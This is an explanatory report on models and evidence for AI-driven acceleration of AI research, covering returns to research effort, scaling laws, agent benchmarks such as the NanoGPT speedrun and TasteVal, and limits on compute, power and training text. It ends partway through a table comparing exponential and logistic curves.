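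Before full automation, people and AI work side by side. Let total research effort be L = H + C·A, where H is constant human effort and C·A is AI effort, and let s be AI's share of the total. Growth accelerates without more people or chips once r·s exceeds 1. If r is 3, AI has to supply more than a third of the effort, and if r is 1.2, more than 83%. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough. The condition treats people and AI as interchangeable. If some tasks still need people, additional AI effort counts for less and the feedback is weaker. This condition and the section's other calculations without a named source are original arithmetic.

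### One case that slows and one that accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. At first the chips can run one researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the previous one (6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the workforce only doubles each time. If each takes 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continued indefinitely, these shrinking times add up to eight months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the second to about 1.7.

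If we ignore duplicated work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of one month, this gives:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

With r at 3, all further doublings would take only about another week. With r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to the current yearly progress of the best AI systems from software and hardware combined. So progress can be fast in the first year even if the feedback fizzles out. The slowdown becomes obvious later, as software doubles about 5.5 times in the first year, 2 times in the second and 1.2 times in the third.

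The slowing case also shows how logarithmic growth could arise. With r at 0.7, the number of doublings after t months is 3.4·ln(1 + 0.35t), which is the logarithmic curve from the start of this account and has no ceiling. An index that adds the same number of points for every doubling of software would rise logarithmically, while A would rise much faster, roughly as t^2.3. If software had been growing exponentially until then, the index would rise in a straight line and then logarithmically, and A would grow exponentially and then as a power of time, so neither scale would show an exponential turning into a logarithm.

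### Estimates of r

The parameter r also applies to research done by people, so it can be estimated from past data before AI takes over the research. Forethought draws mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of how fast algorithms became more efficient as the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
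| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, the field in the table closest to today's leading AI systems. Even there, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, and the number of researchers is only a proxy for the work they do. The estimate in the last row is even cruder. It divides the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

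These figures measure efficiency, but software progress also gives AI systems new abilities. Techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, add further gains. Forethought thinks each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and arrives at a best guess of about 1 to 4. For comparison, a similar calculation for AI chips between 2006 and 2022 gives about 5.

The guess then falls to about 0.5 to 2, because all the data come from years in which compute was also growing quickly.

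### Are experiments and training runs bottlenecks?

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. Much of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may therefore have come from growth in computing power. If that growth stops, a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could design experiments better, catch bugs before a run and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. It could also use methods that need little compute, such as better prompts or better software around an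 existing model.

But such workarounds have drawbacks and may themselves slow research. Each new generation of hardware also lets researchers try algorithms that only work at that scale, and the first to try them find the easy improvements. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers don't get a new scale to explore, even if their experiments become more efficient. Forethought regards the compute objection as unresolved.

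The other bottleneck is training time. The largest training runs take months, and if every generation of AI has to train its successor from scratch, progress can't outpace the training runs. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. If every run is shorter than the last, the need to retrain delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. This argument depends on training runs being able to keep getting shorter almost indefinitely.

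Forethought considers an explosion driven by software alone "at least decently likely" once AI can do all AI research, if chips are held constant and people don't intervene. The evidence that the threshold is crossed is weaker than the evidence for fast early progress, which needs only a large supply of AI researchers.

### Growth towards a software ceiling

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because hardware limits how capable software can become. For example, no software will make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add this limit to the model and ask how much progress would happen before growth slows.

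They start when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From surveys of researchers and simple calculations, they estimate that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Their estimate of r begins with the figure for image recognition and goes through five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
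|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware opens up easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software matures, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on individual steps. The first adjustment, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Without it, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

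Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researchers. Part of this distance comes from comparing the 10²⁸ arithmetic operations they assume it takes to train such a system with the roughly 10²⁴ in a human lifetime of learning. The rest comes from ways a learner could improve on people. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer per connection than AI developers consider efficient. Human experts also spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their work. Davidson and Houlden admit that this second part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

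In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. The table applies the published rules to roughly the median values: a first doubling in 11 days, a starting r of 1.2, a ceiling 40 doublings away, and allowances for duplicated work and scarce compute.

| Doubling | r at the time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 8th | 0.99 | 10 days |
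| 16th | 0.75 | 12 days |
| 21st | 0.60 | 20 days |
| 26th | 0.45 | 7 weeks |
| 31st | 0.30 | 8 months |

In the model, software doubles about 25 times in the first year, 4 or 5 times in the second and fewer than twice in the third. Progress accelerates only slightly, as the fastest doubling is only about a day shorter than the first. Nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which the model takes as an input, while an r slightly above 1 delays the slowdown.

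Across their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find a probability of about 60% that AI would make at least three years of progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about 20% that it would make ten. They consider thirty years of progress in one year out of reach unless AI moves to a different paradigm. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and place little confidence in the exact numbers. The model holds compute constant, and growing compute would add to the progress.

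### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equations so far, growth that accelerates in this way reaches infinity at a finite date unless a ceiling stops it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this link comes from the choice of formula. In these models, the rate of improvement depends on a power of the level, dA/dt = k·A^m. (Ord writes the exponent as r, but this is not the returns parameter. In the notation above, m = 1 + λ − β, so m and the returns parameter pass 1 at the same point.) With other formulas, growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date.

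If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which A reaches infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity. If it is infinite, A can still grow faster than any exponential, as it does when dA/dt = A·ln A, but it has a finite value on every date.

| Rate of improvement, dA/dt | Growth of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
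|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | Logarithmic | No |
| Constant | Linear | No |
| √A | Proportional to t² | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A·ln A | Double exponential | No |
| A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

The first row matters for the hypothesis that capability growth becomes logarithmic. A grows logarithmically only if its rate of improvement falls exponentially as A rises. Even a rate proportional to A^(−999) makes A grow as t^0.001, which eventually outpaces any logarithm. The Jones equation contains only powers, so it can't produce a logarithmic curve in A, however steeply returns diminish.

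The number of AI researchers, A, can grow at a rate of A·ln A if each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. But the formulas between exponential growth and a singularity cover a narrow range, and a small change in how quickly ideas become harder to find would move growth outside it. Ord would give these formulas little attention if research feedback worked continuously, but it does not.

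### Generation time

An AI system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can speed up the research that produces its successor. The feedback therefore works in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

If A starts at 1 and improves continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If instead each round of feedback takes one unit of time and adds A², A is only 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and over 3 million after the next four. This is still faster than exponential growth, but each round adds a finite amount. As long as the time per round can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so there is no singularity, however large the gain per round.

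A singularity, meaning unlimited growth in a finite time, requires the generation times (how long each step of improvement takes) to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them have a finite sum. Solomonoff's early model of AI progress had this property. In it, AI researchers run on computers, so doubling computer speed halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the generation times instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and no singularity occurs. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the total gain is infinite. The gain per step can shrink, provided that the gains still add up without limit.

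Forethought suggests that training runs could eventually approach zero duration, while Ord expects them to reach a floor. An AI system can already rewrite its own prompts in seconds, but such short loops improve only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Ord's theorem is mathematical, but his expectation of a floor is a judgement, and he doesn't estimate how low the floor might be. He recommends that governments consider requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

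If there is a limit to how short each loop can get, and each loop yields the same percentage gain, Ord expects growth in four phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, the loops get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

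The equation for this last phase shows how a small term can change the long-run shape. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA. Subtracting a second term gives logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is 1% of the ceiling K, the extra term reduces the growth rate by only 1%. It halves the growth rate when A is half of K and stops growth when A reaches K. Early measurements would therefore look exponential unless they were very precise. Ord makes the same point about faster-than-exponential growth, which could also fit the data well for a time before some limit becomes important. He lists several possible limits, from the supply of training data to the physics of silicon chips, and some could take effect long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence itself.

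Research feedback could still make progress much faster without changing the shape of the curve. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. He also expects feedback to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. On any steeper curve, the same lag in time means a larger gap in capability.

### How strong the feedback is now

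The estimates from Forethought and from Davidson and Houlden concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback can already sustain itself. METR, where two of these economists work, says it is interested in the question because forecasts of AI risk depend on whether one expects capabilities to accelerate (METR, 2026).

By self-sustaining acceleration, the economists mean that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition multiplies three responses:

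(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through the loop, to another improvement of more than 1%, the process accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the feedback to be self-sustaining, each additional point on the ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with 4 at 15%. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, but they see evidence that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that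 it will cross the threshold soon.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. On a logarithmic scale, 9% per point is about 0.6 of the threshold. If that ratio stayed constant, each improvement would lead to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5. Long-run growth would be about 2.5 times as fast as with people and chips alone, but it would still depend on both continuing to grow.

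The inputs to this calculation are poorly known. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to 10-fold, for all software improvements together. For pretraining at the largest scale, the lowest estimate is 2.5-fold. If research effort triples every year, the return to research is about 0.8 with 2.5-fold growth and 2.1 with 10-fold growth. That difference alone is enough to move the result across the threshold. There are no public data on how much compute AI companies use to run AI systems for research. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which companies earn more revenue from better AI and use it to buy more chips.

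Crossing the threshold once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI may help with only some parts of the work, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that stage cannot make the process more than twice as efficient. Growth then stalls until AI can improve the other stage too. Spurts are most likely where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less likely in the design of new architectures. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other work, so an acceleration in AI research might have little visible effect on the wider economy.

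### When r is uncertain

The central estimates of r are close to 1, where small differences in r matter most. The table uses the lower end, centre and upper end of the estimates for image recognition, with the first doubling taking one month and no ceiling on growth.

| r | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 months | 2 years | Almost 14 years |
| 1.4 | 3.5 months | 5 months | 5.5 months |
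| 2.4 | 2.6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Data from a single field are therefore compatible with a millionfold improvement in three months or in fourteen years. Simulations can't reduce this uncertainty, because their probabilities come from their input ranges. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%, which is the share of their chosen range for r that lies above 1.

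Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future relation between level and speed, so Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period, however precise, can settle the question without strong assumptions about the formula. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would look hyperbolic to someone using the standard equation, but if the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity.

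The models are more reliable about what each outcome requires than about timing. With a fixed stock of chips, software progress can keep accelerating only if r stays above 1. A singularity also requires generation times to shrink towards zero. If generation times have a minimum or software can improve only so far, the most extreme growth is temporary. The models can't predict when growth will slow. Genewein and colleagues note that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when such frictions will set in.

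The largest gap in the evidence is the value of r when compute stops growing. Historically, the number of researchers and the supply of chips rose together, so the data do not show whether ideas or larger experiments drove software progress.

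## Returns to compute and research effort

Experiments can partly separate the effects of research effort and compute, which are mixed together in the historical record. A developer can train the same kind of model with ten times the compute, or a tester can give people and AI systems the same problem and compare what each achieves per dollar. The results are evidence about the shape of the growth curve but don't show who leads.

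### Compute that multiplies and compute that adds up

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, C = a + b·ln X, then exponentially growing compute gives a straight line in time. If compute instead grows by a constant amount each year, so that X = X₀ + ct, capability becomes logarithmic in time:

C = a + b·ln X₀ + b·ln(1 + ct/X₀)

With ten points per tenfold increase, three possible paths for compute give these total gains in points:

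| Years | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 1.4-fold a year | Compute grows by the starting amount each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 69.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

Fivefold growth is about the recent pace for the largest training runs. The 1.4-fold path is roughly what a constant budget would buy, since computation per dollar improves about 1.4-fold each year on the trend used in Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). Only the last column shows logarithmic growth. It starts out ahead of the 1.4-fold path, but in the tenth year it adds 0.4 points while the 1.4-fold path still adds 1.5.

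If investors stopped raising their spending, capability on this scale would still rise in a straight line, but less steeply. Growth would become logarithmic only if computation also stopped getting cheaper by a steady percentage each year, or if returns to compute got worse.

If the scale is the ECI, the time horizon would switch from growing exponentially to growing as a power of time, which is how software grows in the research-feedback model when r is below 1.

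### What ten times more training compute buys

The first controlled evidence came from training many language models of different sizes. Such a model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. A common form of the relation is

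L = E + k·C^(−a)

where C now stands for training compute, E is the loss that remains however much compute goes in, and k and a are constants. Take invented values: E is 1.7, the loss starts at 2.0, and a is 0.15.

| Training compute | Loss | Avoidable loss (L − E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 0.11 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about a hundred times the compute. Measured in loss, returns are worse than logarithmic, because each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before. The number of times avoidable loss has halved, however, grows exactly logarithmically with compute.

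Genewein and colleagues consider such laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. But a reliable forecast of loss isn't a forecast of what a model can do. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right, and its error rate per step is proportional to its avoidable loss. With a 10% error rate at the start:

| Training compute | Error per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length it completes half the time |
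|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 100 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% | 55 steps |

Loss falls smoothly, but success on the short task already shows diminishing returns while the long task is only starting to become possible. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time doubles in every row. If compute grew exponentially, this length would too.

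Real tasks are less tidy, because people and AI systems can notice and correct errors. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that models keep improving with more data because the world contains many rare things, some of which appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. If so, a small fall in average loss could hide a large gain on a rare but useful subject.

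### Practice and thinking time

Developers no longer use compute only to train models on text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. After training, the model can also use more compute on each answer by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Developers call the compute used at this stage inference compute.

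Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the returns to inference compute and RL compute using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a later chart for o3, o1's successor, the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

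Ord combined this with estimates that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining (the initial training on text). Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. To match the gain from one such generation with RL alone, a developer would need about a million times more RL compute.

RL was nevertheless a bargain at first, because developers started with so little of it. If pretraining and RL are the only training costs, the price of another tenfold increase depends on how large RL already is:

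| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Resulting increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

The first two increases together barely double the total. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached 100% by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, further gains from compute would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which a developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

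This is a plausible mechanism for a slowdown, but the evidence for it is limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the training curves come from one company and cover only one mathematics competition. They also reflect the RL methods of 2024 and 2025, and a more efficient method would give a different slope.

Nesov raised the possibility of a harder limit, that RL might mostly bring out abilities the model already has. In one experiment he cited, models did better after RL when they had a single attempt at each problem. But given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the original models solved more problems than the RL-trained ones. RL had made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. Nesov left open whether much more RL would create new abilities, as it had in the game-playing program AlphaZero,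 and expected the answer to be mostly clear by 2028.

Longer reasoning may make AI agents more expensive to run. Ord warns that if their cost rises faster than their time horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this hasn't happened, because frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen. If a person costs $150 an hour, a model would complete a 16-hour task for about $72 instead of $2,400. Even at a constant 3%, the cost of a task at the horizon doubles whenever the horizon does, so customers may accept the price while demand for chips keeps multiplying.

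### People and AI agents on one problem

Returns to research effort are harder to measure than returns to compute because few research projects record how much effort each improvement took. METR (2026) found a partial exception in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

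METR estimated the human effort at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour, by interviewing two prolific contributors and having an AI model estimate the work behind each change. Up to about the 19th record, a 1% gain cost about $200, because contributors mostly borrowed known techniques. After that, a 1% gain took about 16 hours, which METR rounds to $2,500, and the cost stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

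That surprising stability corresponds to a β near zero in the research-feedback equation, meaning that ideas did not get noticeably harder to find and constant effort produced exponential improvement. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates of effort are also weak. The AI judge's figures matched the contributors' own only loosely, and neither set includes the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. Over the whole contest, the estimated effort needed for a 1% gain rose about twelvefold, though omitting the work behind the borrowed ideas made the early gains look easier than they were.

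METR then let six AI models work on the problem alone, starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 per run for the models and their experiments. It summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same gain. People would achieve more than the agent only on budgets above this horizon.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no speed-up that survived re-testing, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

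The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a human improvement really costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

In most runs, progress came early and then levelled off. According to METR, even if an agent is cheaper than a person for the first $3,000, running it again would add little, because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and the first run finds most of them. This is a problem for the simplest view of automated research, in which a million copies of an AI researcher do a million times the work.

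The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models but described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the network just before the finish. He liked GPT-5.5's improvement to how the program loads its data.

METR's result may understate what AI contributes. The starting point already included some AI-made improvements, which left less for the agents to find. Experiments took up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, though METR thinks a cheaper setup would probably not have raised the largest speed-up. METR also tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the test did not include newer models, including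 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a later experiment with newer models, had a very different outcome. It tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model proposed experiments, and a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each of the eight tasks allowed 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the standard.

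Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best expert in less than half the computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. If agents are both better and cheaper on a task, the two cost curves may never cross, which would leave METR's horizon undefined. METR expected this to happen at some point.

The multiplier of the best models, which measures how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But in the same runs, the models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

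Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which favours AI systems. But in much frontier research, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on a training run before learning whether an idea works at full scale. The experiments are evidence of rapid progress in one part of AI research, but neither measures how much faster a whole company's research has become.

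### How long the inputs can keep growing

Since 2020, the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Part of this growth comes from longer training runs, which have become about 1.4 times longer each year. If a run would take more than about nine months, it is more economical to start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

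Spending on compute is still rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In May 2026, Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings or outside finance to keep expanding at the same pace.

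The world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading companies' spending. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Leading developers can outgrow total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if a group started with a quarter of all compute and expanded its own fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need the entire supply within about three years. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the total. The effect of this limit on a developer's lead would depend on how the chips were divided among developers.

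Some of the past growth also came from resources that already existed. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and most of the text for training was already digital. Chipmakers could shift production to AI quickly, but once AI takes most of the suitable capacity, they have to build new factories.

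Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in AI compute will slow because larger projects take longer. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy $1 billion worth in about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion, developers need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year between a decision and its result, so investors who want to see results before spending ten times more have to wait longer each time. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as the previous trend implied.

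The argument assumes that investors wait. They might act on earlier signs of success, and builders sometimes work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far the figures do not show the slowdown. Epoch AI based its forecast on 2.2-fold yearly growth at OpenAI, less than the threefold growth it reported in November 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But these sites result from decisions made one to three years earlier, so they can't yet show what investors will do at ten times the scale.

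Building power plants causes similar delays. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI, which expects AI projects to fall at the fast end of that range.

Training text could run short sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and will grow by half by 2030. Nesov calculated that a model trained with 2026's computing power might ideally use 400 trillion tokens, and that one trained on a 2028 system might ideally use 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets disclosed by early 2025 held about 40 trillion tokens. Repeating text up to five times is almost as good as using new text, and up to fifteen repetitions still help somewhat. Even so, training on 1,400 trillion tokens would take 14 passes through a dataset of 100 trillion.

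Nesov assumes a model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, which saves compute but requires about six times more text for each parameter (adjustable number) in use. Nesov's estimates are also extrapolated from much smaller training runs. If text runs short, developers can turn to video or to RL, where the model generates its own practice data. A shortage would hurt pretraining most, so its effect on overall progress depends on how well these alternatives work.

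### A slower pace without a ceiling

Nesov also estimated when growth in compute will slow. By his estimate, the computing power of frontier training systems grows 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and the cost of a system grows 2.35-fold. If this continues, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought investors would refuse to fund unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending levels off at that point, compute will grow only as fast as computation gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

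Capability would keep rising rather than plateau, but each tenfold increase in compute would take almost seven years instead of under two. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, it would follow a straight line with about a quarter of the previous slope. One reply below the essay calls this kind of progress a "logarithmic slog at an exponential expense". Another commenter, who allowed for continued growth in chip production, estimated a slowdown by a factor of 2.8, compared with Nesov's 3.7.

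A slowdown in compute would also take time to affect AI progress, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and could keep finding better algorithms for their existing chips. For these reasons, a third commenter expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. These dates are informal judgements from 2025 and depend on how much money AI earns.

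Better algorithms could offset much of the slowdown in compute growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. Before the slowdown, raw compute grows 3.55-fold a year by Nesov's figure, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold. After it, raw compute grows about 1.4-fold a year and effective compute 4.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the pace of growth falls by 39% for effective compute, compared with 73% for raw compute. To prevent any slowdown in effective compute, algorithms would have to improve 7.6-fold a year.

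Algorithmic progress may slow from its present pace. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer discoveries. The commenter who gave the later dates guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years.

The opposing view is that AI systems will do enough of the research to make up for the missing chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues there is a good chance that limited compute won't prevent software progress from accelerating. The multipliers in TasteVal lend this some support, since a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours can run twice as many useful experiments, but they don't show that doubling the number of experiments doubles progress.

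Much then depends on whether AI takes over most research before spending levels off. If it does, the AI researchers will have a growing supply of chips for their experiments, and faster progress may attract more investment. If spending levels off first, they will have to make their discoveries with a stock of chips that grows only slowly, and investors will have seen several years of slower progress.

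## Curves fitted to public test results

Many forecasters extend the curve of past test scores without accounting for limits on compute, text or research effort, because nobody knows when these will run short. They usually include only models that set a record on release, which gives a single curve for the best public model at each date. That curve is evidence about the shape of growth but not about which developer stays ahead.

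### Why early data fit both curves

Fitting a curve means choosing a formula and adjusting its constants until the curve passes as close as possible to the data. Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and quadruples every year. The table compares this exponential with a logistic curve that grows at the same rate early on but levels off at 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Ratio |
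|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.0 |
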